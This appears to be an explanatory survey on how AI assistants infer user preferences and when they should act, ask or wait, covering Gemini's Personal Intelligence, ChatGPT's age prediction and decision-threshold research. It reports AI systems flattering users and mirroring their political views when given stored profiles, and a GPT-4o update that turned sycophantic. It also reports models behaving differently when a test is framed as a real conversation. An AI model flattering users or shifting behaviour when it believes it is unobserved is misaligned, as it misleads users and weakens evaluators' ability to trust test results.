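A newer study suggests that models also miss changes that are clear to people. It tested nine models on 27,720 items, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026). The models were almost always right when users stated a change outright, but when a life event implied it, they were right only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. These figures are less reliable than the others because Barlark is a news site written by an AI that warns it may make mistakes.

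If they are correct, a lack of evidence can't be the explanation, since people reached the right answer from the same material. Some models inferred in their written reasoning what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it. Dey and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a suitable reply and writing one.

Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation also raised accuracy by 52 points, but the models then made the opposite mistake and overrode preferences that users had stated explicitly. A developer who corrects one of these errors should therefore test for the other.

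An assistant can answer with an old preference even after the user has clearly stated a new one, if the old one is mentioned again later. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user says they now prefer learning by reading, and later notes that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. Moving this kind of reminder closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B give the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it. The evidence was complete in both cases, so the weaker model's errors came from how it processed the conversation.

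### Stored context and agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers at MIT and Penn State University tested whether it increases as a model learns more about someone (MIT News, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). They had 38 people use a chatbot in daily life for two weeks and collected an average of 90 queries from each. They then compared the answers of five language models with and without this material as context.

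Four of the five models became more agreeable when giving personal advice with the added context. The largest increases came when the model had a condensed profile of the user, which is how many assistants now store memories. Some models also became more agreeable when given random synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Part of the effect may therefore come from the length of the input, and better evidence about the user wouldn't remove that part.

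The researchers also tested whether models mirrored users' views when explaining political topics. Mirroring increased only when the conversations revealed something about those views. Participants said the models had inferred their politics correctly about half the time.

More evidence would probably make the mirroring worse, because a model that infers someone's politics more accurately can imitate them more closely. Even if the inference is accurate and the user enjoys the result, the explanation of the subject will be less accurate. The researchers suggest letting users turn personalization down in long conversations. A developer could also ask the model the same factual question with and without the stored profile. Both answers should give the same facts, though their wording and examples might reasonably differ.

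## What deployed assistants have shown

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a few remarks or a simulated history. Deployed assistants can draw on years of a real person's emails, photos and chats. They still misjudge people, often because the record shows what someone did but not why.

### Google's Personal Intelligence

In January 2026, Google released a test version of Personal Intelligence to some paying subscribers in the United States, which lets its assistant, Gemini, use a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube activity and searches when it answers. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one user's emails and photos often far exceed what the model can read at once, so the system selects items that seem relevant to each request. If it retrieves the receipt for a purchase but not the email about the return, Gemini will reach the wrong conclusion even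 though the inbox contains the information it needed.

Venkatachary lists the mistakes Google knew about at the time. Woodward (2026) adds the golf photos case in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

| What Gemini finds | What it may assume | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of photos of the user at a golf course | The user loves golf | The user goes there for their son |
| A receipt for heavy metal concert tickets | The user enjoys heavy metal | The tickets were a birthday present for a brother |
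| An order for the first book in a series | The user will want the next one | The user returned the book a day later |
| A history with a partner | The user would like an anniversary dinner | The couple has separated |
| Frequent visits to coffee shops | A trip to Australia should centre on coffee shops | The user wanted an ordinary holiday |

Google offers these examples to illustrate what can go wrong, not to report specific incidents. But Venkatachary says that during testing, Gemini confused users' interests with other people's.

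The golf photos are strong evidence that the user spends time at golf courses, but poor evidence that they enjoy golf. If keen golfers and the parents of young golfers are about equally likely to take hundreds of photos there, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1. Another hundred photos would not help, because the son's hobby would explain them too, just as one train journey can explain a series of terse messages.

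A different kind of evidence could help a great deal. Suppose 70% of people with this many golf-course photos love golf, and the other 30% go to the course for someone else. Gemini detects that most of the photos show the same child swinging a club. If 10% of the golf lovers' collections and 80% of the others' show this pattern, the likelihood ratio is 1/8, and the probability that the user loves golf falls from 70% to 23%. Asking the user whether they play would probably answer the question faster.

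In the concert tickets example, Gemini similarly misjudges why someone did something. In the returned book and separation examples, its original guess may have been right until something happened that it missed. In the coffee example, Gemini is right about what the user likes but applies it too widely, the same over-personalization that benchmarks find. In all five cases, Gemini could have a long record and still lack the fact it needs.

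Woodward also describes a success, in which he needed tyres for his family's minivan and Gemini used photos of road trips to Oklahoma to suggest an all-weather option. This is one anecdote from the executive in charge of the product, but it contrasts usefully with the golf photos. A van that makes long trips needs suitable tyres whether or not anyone enjoys the drive, so Gemini only needed information about what the family did. By the same reasoning, it could safely use the golf photos to recommend a café near the course, but not to choose the user a birthday present.

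Neither Venkatachary nor Woodward says how often any of these mistakes occur. The golf error might affect one user in ten or one in ten thousand, and it might become more or less common as people connect more apps. The examples show that a large record does not prevent such errors, but a developer could not use them to decide how many photos or purchases are enough.

### ChatGPT's guess about age

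ChatGPT estimates whether each user is under 18 and changes its behaviour for those it classifies as minors. Age is not a preference, but the system is a rare example of a mass-market assistant using a confidence threshold. OpenAI describes the threshold in words and does not give a number.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's age prediction system considers how long an account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they have given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. Most of these signals are weak individually, since many adults are awake at midnight or ask about school homework. Age is easier to infer than most preferences in one respect, because OpenAI can check some of its guesses against official documents, which don't record preferences such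 as whether someone likes short answers.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that ChatGPT uses the under-18 version if the system is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that the company does this because it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. The company accepts that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy.

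OpenAI based ChatGPT's default for users it knows nothing about on which mistake would do more harm. An assistant would normally treat such users like most of its other users, who in ChatGPT's case are adults.

An adult placed in ChatGPT's under-18 version can appeal through Persona, a company that checks ages from a live selfie or an identity document. If Persona confirms they are an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age. During tests before its wider release in January 2026, the system placed some adult subscribers in the under-18 version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Some objected less to the restrictions than to having to upload a selfie, and one threatened to cancel. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how common it is.

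Complaints are also a biased sample of the system's mistakes. An adult placed in the teen version has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old placed in the adult version may be happy with it and say nothing. If OpenAI judged the system by appeals alone, it would see many of the misclassified adults and almost none of the misclassified minors, and might conclude that the system was too cautious.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI began moving everyone it identified as under 18 into a version of that name. This version has study tools and instructions not to use romantic language or imply that the chatbot has feelings. By November 2026, according to the help page, a new age prediction could move someone out of the adult version even if they had given an adult date of birth and used that version before.

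### How many of the flags are wrong

The only public figure for the system's accuracy comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate could put 12 million minors in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and the system may have improved since.

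The 12% error rate for minors doesn't measure how often the system wrongly flags adults. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, said in August that OpenAI had published neither error rate (interview in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Estimating the share of flagged users who are adults therefore requires an assumption. The table shows this share for three possible error rates for adults, assuming that the system correctly flags 88% of minors.

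| Minors as a share of users | If it flags 1% of adults | If it flags 5% of adults | If it flags 10% of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 51% |
| 20% | 4% | 19% | 31% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Among 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, the system flags 88 of the minors. If it also flags 5% of the 900 adults, 45 of its 133 flags are wrong, or 34%. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were minors, it would flag 44 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags rises because the base rate of minors is lower, even though the system is just as accurate on each group.

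ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, and minors may make up roughly 10% of them. The proportion is probably lower among accounts that claim to belong to adults, where age prediction matters most, because teenagers who give their real age go straight into the teen version. If half of 100 million minors gave their real age, the other 50 million would be mixed in with about 900 million adults. At a 5% error rate for adults, about half of the flags among these accounts would be wrong.

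A high share of wrong flags doesn't necessarily mean the threshold is too low. Suppose OpenAI lowered it so that the system missed 6% of minors instead of 12%, but flagged 10% of adults instead of 5%. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, six million more minors and 45 million more adults would get the teen version. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing one minor is worse than making seven or eight adults prove their age.

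The same arithmetic applies to a rare preference, such as wanting every answer kept short. But adults moved into the teen version get an email about it, while an assistant that wrongly shortens someone's answers may never tell them.

### Accounts that posed as teenagers

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026. Some testers registered as 19-year-olds and then wrote as if they were much younger. According to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), these testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote, repeatedly, that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

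The written rule suggests a different result. It calls for the under-18 version when the system's information about an account is incomplete, as it almost always is for a new account with little history. Apparently the stated age of 19 was enough to keep the system from applying that version.

The test can't measure how often the system misses real teenagers. The testers were presumably adults, so the system may have correctly identified them as adults from when and how they used the accounts. A week may also be too short for signals that depend on long-term use.

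These explanations are less convincing once someone has said that they are 13. Suppose one in five minors with an adult account eventually mentions their real age, and one in 1,000 adults falsely claims to be a child. Minors are then 200 times as likely as adults to make the statement. Even if only 5% of these accounts belong to minors, the statement raises the probability that the user is a minor to 91%. An adult might write the same words while drafting a story or testing a filter, but that probability is high enough to justify at least an age check. The chatbot's reply also suggests that the model that wrote it had information that the age system didn't use.

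ChatGPT's alerts to parents may have a similar weakness. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and disclosed a serious mental health crisis from the teen accounts in conversations lasting up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. The study's only four alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a message.

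That inference is plausible but not certain. OpenAI later explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. But if Common Sense Media is right, the system requires more evidence than necessary before sending an alert. One explicit disclosure should be enough, just as one mention of a severe peanut allergy should be.

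Even when the system gets someone's age right, the response may not suit them. After the launch, replies on the teen accounts were about half as long as before. Common Sense Media considers this mostly an improvement, because shorter messages are easier to read in a crisis. But where clinicians had judged that a reply should point to crisis support, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, according to Fowler. ChatGPT did more often encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen version may not have caused any of these differences. If it did, an adult mistakenly given the teen version could be getting shorter answers without knowing why.

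### Written rules and actual behaviour

OpenAI's rule for uncertain ages, which depends on how sure the system is, is repeated in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, an announcement about the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. For sensitive subjects such as a user's health, Google aims for Gemini not to make assumptions unless the user raises the subject. More evidence doesn't relax this rule. Even if a series of pharmacy receipts made a diagnosis almost certain, Gemini should still not mention the illness while planning a holiday.

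A company's published rules show what it intends, but its models may behave differently. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against their developers' own written principles. They generated 20 prompts for each principle and had each company's model judge its own answers. The models rated 82% of answers as compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

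The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the Google principles came from Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Some low scores also reflect badly worded rules. One OpenAI principle called for generic advice and a disclaimer in emergencies, so the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR.

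In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. A rule against unwarranted assumptions about users could fail in the same way if training rewarded answers that merely felt personal.

### What users can see and correct

Google leaves Personal Intelligence off until a user turns it on, and the user chooses which apps to connect. Gemini is designed to explain which personal information it used, and the user can ask if it doesn't. A user can also correct Gemini in the chat, regenerate an answer without personalization, or start a temporary chat that uses no personal information.

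ChatGPT users can correct written memories, though they can't see everything that ChatGPT draws on. They have less control over the guess about their age. They can see whether the system treats them as under 18, but they can't edit their date of birth. Anyone moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, while for other users the option depends on the account. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off ChatGPT's memory for the teenager.

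A correction replaces an inference with a stated preference, so a user who tells Gemini "I don't like golf" gives it better evidence than hundreds of photos would. But Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections, particularly ambiguous ones. A user might say that they don't usually eat steak and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. "Usually" allows exceptions, so Gemini could reasonably suggest a steakhouse for a special occasion, but not as a routine choice.

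Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. A holiday built around coffee shops looks odd, but the mistake in another of Venkatachary's examples is harder to spot. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini suggests only running socks. The user may never realise that it left out the everyday socks they wanted.

The option to regenerate an answer without personalization avoids this problem because it lets the user compare the two versions. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of consenting users to choose between answers with and without personal information. It could then measure how often personalization helps and how often it does harm. Breaking down the results by how much the company knew about each user would show whether a longer record improves the answers.

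## Setting the confidence at which an assistant acts

A company that measures how often personalization helps its users, and how often it harms them, can use the results to decide how sure its assistant should be before acting on a guess. Suppose that tailoring an answer to a correct guess makes it better than the default response by an amount B, the benefit, and that tailoring it to a wrong guess makes it worse by an amount L, the loss. The default scores 0. If p is the probability that the guess is right, acting on it has an expected score of:

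*pB − (1 − p)L*

Acting beats the default when this score is above 0, which happens when:

*p > L / (B + L)*

If the benefit of a correct guess (B) equals the loss from a wrong one (L), the confidence threshold is 50%. For the traveller asking about Peru, a correct guess saves some skimming, but a wrong one could remove advice the traveller needed. If that loss is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%. Only the ratio of L to B affects the threshold, so a developer can measure both in any shared unit.

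### When the assistant can ask

Suppose asking a question lowers the score by c because it takes the user's time and attention, and the user's reply always reveals whether they hold the preference. If they do, the assistant tailors its answer and gains B. Otherwise it gives the default answer. Asking therefore has an expected score of pB − c.

Asking beats the default when pB is more than c. Compared with acting straight away, asking costs c but avoids the loss L whenever the guess is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − p. Acting straight away is better once (1 − p)L is less than c. This gives two cut-offs:

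- Below c/B, use the default.
- Between c/B and 1 − c/L, ask.
- Above 1 − c/L, act without asking.

With B = 1, L = 3 and c = 0.3, the cut-offs for asking and acting are 30% and 90%. Each of the earlier cues is four times as common among people who hold the preference as among those who don't. If 5% of users hold a preference, the assistant's confidence stays below 30% after one cue, reaches the asking range after two and passes 90% after four. If half of users hold it, confidence starts in the asking range before any cues and passes 90% after two.

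An assistant that asks after the second cue usually won't need the third and fourth. The upper cut-off matters when several cues arrive before the assistant has a chance to ask, as in a long stored history. If it can't ask at all, the threshold is 75% again, which takes three cues for the rare preference and one for the common one. Being able to ask therefore raises the confidence an assistant needs before it acts without asking.

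The table shows how the cut-offs change with the loss from a wrong guess, keeping B at 1 and c at 0.3.

| Loss from a wrong guess | Threshold if it can't ask | Range in which it should ask | Cues needed to act without asking, 5% preference | Cues needed, 50% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | None | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% to 70% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 30% to 90% | 4 | 2 |
| 19 | 95% | 30% to 98% | 6 | 3 |

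The top row might describe a short reply with an offer of a longer one, and the bottom row an order that the user can't cancel. In the top row, asking the user a question causes more trouble than it could prevent. A low threshold can also be right when failing to act does the most harm, which is why ChatGPT treats some users of uncertain age as minors.

Users' answers aren't always accurate, because they may misunderstand a question or agree out of politeness. If answers are right 90% of the time, the asking range for L = 3 shrinks from 30%–90% to 50%–86%. An unreliable answer is least useful near the ends of the range, where the assistant already has a fairly good idea of what to do.

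The cue counts also assume that the cues are independent. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for cues from one sitting, the probability of the rare preference never rises above about 46%, however many terse messages the assistant sees. To become more confident, it would have to ask the user or wait for another sitting.

### Mixed initiative and the 1999 threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived cut-offs of this kind for *mixed-initiative* systems, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It learned to make the estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them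 relevant to scheduling.

Horvitz gave separate values to acting and not acting, both for a user who wants the service and for one who doesn't. In terms of these four values, B is how much better acting is than not acting for a user who wants the service, and L is how much worse it is for a user who doesn't. Only these two differences affect the threshold, so the default doesn't need to score 0 for everyone.

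The cut-offs can also change from moment to moment. The cut-off for opening a calendar window should rise when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted window is then more annoying. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to open a calendar they want is then worse for them. LookOut let users set the value of each outcome or choose the two cut-offs directly. Horvitz reports measurements of how long people read a message before they were ready for help, but no test of whether the cut-offs improved the service.

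### When to stop collecting evidence

An assistant that isn't sure enough to act can also wait for more evidence. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) introduced a way to choose between two explanations without fixing the number of observations in advance. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations so far, accepts one explanation if the product passes an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

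In the earlier example, a terse message has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a long one has a ratio of 1/4. If the limits are 19 and 1/19, the test stops as soon as one kind of message leads the other by three. It is wrong about 1.5% of the time and needs 4.8 messages on average. A test that used a fixed number of messages and went with the majority would need 11 to be as accurate.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. This is a strong argument against rules like "personalize after ten messages", which make the assistant wait too long for some users and not long enough for others. But the proof assumes a choice between two exactly specified explanations, and an assistant rarely knows its likelihood ratios that precisely.

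The assistant's guess can also be unreliable even when error rates are low. The limit of 19 corresponds to error rates of about 5%. For a preference held by 5% of users, a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so the assistant would be 50% sure. A developer using Wald's method should set the limits from the base rate and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, rather than from a conventional error rate. Reaching 90% confidence takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171 from a base rate of 5%, but only 9 from a base rate of 50%.

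### The value of a question

The *value of information* is how much better an assistant can expect to do by learning something before deciding. In the example with L = 3, learning the truth is worth 0.3 when the guess has a 30% chance of being right, 0.75 at 75%, and 0.3 again at 90%. The two cut-offs are where this value equals the loss from asking the question. If that loss were more than 0.75, the question would never be worth asking.

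The value of asking a question depends on whether the answer could change what the assistant does. An assistant may be completely unsure whether a traveller prefers trains or buses, but asking is pointless if only a bus goes to the destination. A method that asks questions only to reduce its uncertainty would still ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then generates possible questions, simulates the answers and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks the best question only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting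 now.

The researchers tested REVOIR on two tasks. In ADAPT, an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users included in the examples. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44%. The researchers reported a gain of 13 to 15 percentage points for REVOIR, with one-fifth as many questions.

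REVOIR also satisfied about 6 percentage points more preferences than an assistant that always asked. The researchers had set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so REVOIR mostly stopped when another question had no expected benefit. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. The examples of what other people prefer therefore accounted for part of its success.

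The other task, CondAmbigQA, uses questions with several possible meanings, such as who won a title when no year is given. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answers given without clarification scored 0.49 out of 1. REVOIR scored 0.54 after about two clarifying questions and 0.55 after five or six. A method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold scored 0.52 after about four questions. The same model with an ordinary prompt scored 0.54 after about four questions, so REVOIR's main advantage here was asking fewer questions.

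In another version of this task, users could correct a bad answer. REVOIR needed two to four questions and corrections in total, compared with 12 for the method with the uncertainty threshold. If the user can fix a mistake in a few words, L is small and trying an answer may be better than asking first. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not replace this calculation. At higher reasoning settings, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little.

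Language models played the users in both tasks. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. It might not ask whether the traveller has been at high altitude before, even if a follow-up about what happened would be valuable.

### Why one threshold can't suit every guess

Even if an assistant's confidence is perfectly accurate, a fixed threshold can lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose the traveller asks for a list of restaurants and then about altitude sickness. A restaurant list that is too short might do as much harm as a suitably short one does good, so the assistant should shorten the list only if it is more than 50% sure that the traveller wants short answers. For altitude sickness, the harm might be nine times the benefit, so the threshold should be 90%. An assistant that uses 75% for both will wrongly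 leave the restaurant list long when it is 60% sure, and wrongly shorten the altitude sickness answer when it is 80% sure.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four kinds of task, including shopping and predicting which flight a user would choose, based on five earlier choices. In one test, a correct guess was worth 1 point when the model was identifying an animal and 10 when it was diagnosing an illness. The method that calculated the value of each question matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds that the researchers tuned by hand for each task and each penalty for asking a question.

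The probability of a preference also doesn't account for how good the assistant's suggestion would be. The assistant may be 95% sure that the traveller would welcome a restaurant tip but know of no good restaurant in Cusco. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act unprompted, shows when a threshold on probability alone is guaranteed to work. The advantage of acting must rise with the probability, and everything else that affects the decision must stay the same or be averaged in correctly. In practice, the task, the quality of the suggestion and how busy the user is all vary.

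How wrong the guess might be also matters. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that each of two users wants 100-word responses. If the first user's next most likely preference is 130 words and the second's is 800, acting on the guess is much riskier for the second user, even though the assistant is equally confident in both guesses.

When several assistants work for the same person, their questions also compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models assistants that can search old records, ask the user, or continue with the parts of a task that don't depend on the answer. An assistant with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because the user can reply while it works. An assistant can't decide from its own uncertainty alone which question the user should answer first, because that depends on all the questions waiting.

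The model counts the penalty for interrupting the user separately from the penalties for answering and waiting. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The policy assumed that the assistants knew how likely each search was to succeed, which real assistants would have to estimate.

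Some actions require permission no matter how confident the assistant is. Tang and colleagues argue that an assistant must verify permission rather than infer it from behaviour. Being 99% sure that a traveller would like a certain flight may justify recommending it, but not buying it.

### Measuring calibration for each preference

The thresholds work only if the assistant is well calibrated. To check this, a developer can record the assistant's probability for each guess, find out whether the guess matched what the user wanted, and calculate the *expected calibration error*. The developer sorts the guesses into confidence bands, such as 70% to 80%, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of guesses in each band.

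The developer should compare confidence with accuracy separately for each preference, because overconfidence on one can cancel out underconfidence on another. Suppose an assistant makes, with 80% confidence, 100 guesses that users want short answers and 100 that they want metric units. If 65 of the first set and 95 of the second are right, overall accuracy is 80%. But if a right guess gains 1 point (B = 1) and a wrong one loses 3 (L = 3), acting on the guesses about length would lose an average of 0.4 points per guess.

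Detecting such errors takes a fair amount of data. With 100 guesses at 80% confidence, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is still about 2.5. A rare preference may not produce enough confident guesses for a reliable check, so the assistant should ask about it more often until there are more results.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If 5% of users hold a preference, an assistant that gives every user a 5% chance of holding it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell users apart. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well the assistant distinguishes between users. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the user has the preference and 0 if not.

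The guesses a developer checks also need to be representative. Tang and colleagues point out that a system gets a rejection when it makes a bad suggestion, but no such feedback when it stays silent and the user would have welcomed help. A developer who checks only the guesses the assistant acted on can't discover that the threshold is too high. The random sample of consenting users suggested earlier would avoid this problem if it included users to whom the assistant gave the default.

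### Equal probabilities that call for different actions

Suppose an assistant estimates an 80% chance that each of two users wants a short answer. It has no history with the first user, so its estimate comes from the fact that 80% of people always want short answers and the rest never do. The second user has picked the short answer in 80 of 100 earlier choices, with no pattern the assistant can find.

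With B = 1 and L = 3, acting on the guess for the next 50 answers gives an expected score of 10 for either user. Each question subtracts 0.3 from the score. Asking the first user once settles all 50 answers and raises the expected score to 39.7, while asking the second user settles only the next answer and raises it to 10.3. A question can be far more valuable when the guess is based on population data, even though the probability is the same.

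Acting on the population figure also gives one new user in five the wrong length every time, until something corrects the guess, whereas the second user gets the wrong length about one time in five. *Vision* makes a similar distinction for home assistants, and proposes that they take a reversible action when a familiar user's choices vary.

An assistant should therefore store both the probability and how much individual evidence it has. Otherwise it can't tell whether one more answer would settle the matter or hardly change its guess. The calculation also shows why it can be worth asking about a lasting preference when it isn't worth asking about a passing wish. If the answer will be useful 50 times, the burden of asking is only 0.006 per use.

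### Alternatives to a hard cut-off

With a hard cut-off at 75% confidence, an assistant doesn't tailor its answers at all at 74% but fully tailors them at 76%. *Partial tailoring* avoids this jump by changing the answer more as confidence grows. *Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026) describes a method for models that handle images and text. The model is given the user's profile as input, and the method further adjusts the scores of possible answers to fit that profile. It scales this adjustment by how clearly the profile favours one answer. With two possible answers, the scale would be 0 for an even split, 0.53 for a 90–10 split and 0.92 for 99–1. A scale of 0 doesn't return the model to its default response, because the profile is still in its input.

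Partial tailoring suits preferences that are a matter of degree. If the assistant is unsure whether someone wants 100 words or 300, an answer of 200 may be acceptable either way. Partial tailoring doesn't work for a choice between Portuguese and English, because an answer half in each language would suit almost nobody. Horvitz recommends a related approach, in which software does less but does it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week.

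A *reversible trial* reduces the loss from a wrong guess. If the assistant gives a short answer with an easy way to expand it, L might fall from 3 to 0.25 and the threshold from 75% to 20%. Whether the user expands the answer is also evidence of their preference, if they know the longer version exists. This wouldn't work for omitted safety advice, because someone who doesn't know a warning is missing has no reason to expand the answer.

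An assistant can also state its assumption so that the user can correct it. *Vision* suggests explanations such as "you accepted it on the last three workdays", with replies like "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". Such explanations are much more informative than "I am 72% confident", but they take time to read, and *Vision* warns that they can sometimes make people rely more on incorrect suggestions. An assistant should probably add a brief note only when an assumption would significantly change the answer.

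The assistant can lower its confidence in a preference as the evidence ages. Suppose it is 95% sure of a preference held by 5% of users, and each month there is a 3% chance that the user's preference becomes no more predictable than a random person's. Its confidence falls below 90% after two months and to about 67% after a year. With the cut-offs of 30% and 90%, it should start asking again after two months but shouldn't return to the default for about three and a half years. Lowering confidence gradually keeps useful evidence that a fixed expiry date would discard, without treating an old guess as if it were new.

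Each of these alternatives still requires some estimate of confidence. They mainly reduce the harm from a wrong estimate, so they are most useful early on, when the assistant has little evidence.

### Whether questions annoy people

People come to an assistant for answers and may object to being questioned, though how much a question annoys them may depend on whether it helps. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask about missing details of an image. They removed details from a full description, let the model question a simulated user, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered.

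They then compared the trained model with the original in a preregistered study of 76 people and 456 rounds. Participants saw a picture, wrote a request for a similar one, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting images were also more similar to the pictures participants had seen.

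Conversations contained fewer questions but averaged 267 words instead of 195, because individual questions and answers were longer. The researchers didn't measure how tiring people found this. Participants were paid, could earn a bonus for good results and had the target picture in front of them, so they may have been more patient than someone planning a holiday. Both models asked questions until the participant stopped them, so the study shows that better questions help, but not that asking questions is better than asking none.

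The trained models found it harder to decide when to stop asking questions. In tests with simulated users, the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when they chose how many questions to ask than when they asked one for each missing detail.

Each additional question probably also burdens the user more than the last. A developer could count the fifth question in a conversation as a greater burden than the first, or let users set an *asking budget*, as *Vision* proposes. Before asking, an assistant should check whether the user has already given the answer elsewhere. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so after enough failures the assistant should stop looking and ask.

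### Whether anyone can estimate the costs

B, L and c are hard to measure, and different users would give them different values. But any threshold implies a judgment about them. A developer who requires 90% confidence when the assistant can't ask is assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that a wrong guess does nine times as much harm as a correct guess does good. Stating the estimates lets others challenge that assumption.

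Rough estimates of the loss may also be good enough. In the main example, if the true loss is 6 instead of 3, the upper cut-off rises from 90% to 95%, and the rare preference needs five cues instead of four. A loss of 30 would raise the requirement to six. An error in estimating the strength of the cues matters far more, since a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4 raises the requirement to 13. A developer with limited time should therefore measure how strong the cues are before refining the loss estimates.

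The decision to ask is more sensitive to c, the burden a question places on the user. Doubling c from 0.3 to 0.6 shrinks the asking range from 30%–90% to 60%–80%. This burden varies between users and situations, which is a reason to let people adjust c. REVOIR, for example, works with limits on how many words a user is willing to read and write.

### Models that misjudge their own confidence

Language models' stated confidence may be a poor basis for a threshold for acting. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with how often the items they recommended appeared in a given catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition and depended more on the model than on the catalogue. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident therefore depended largely on how accurate it was on that catalogue.

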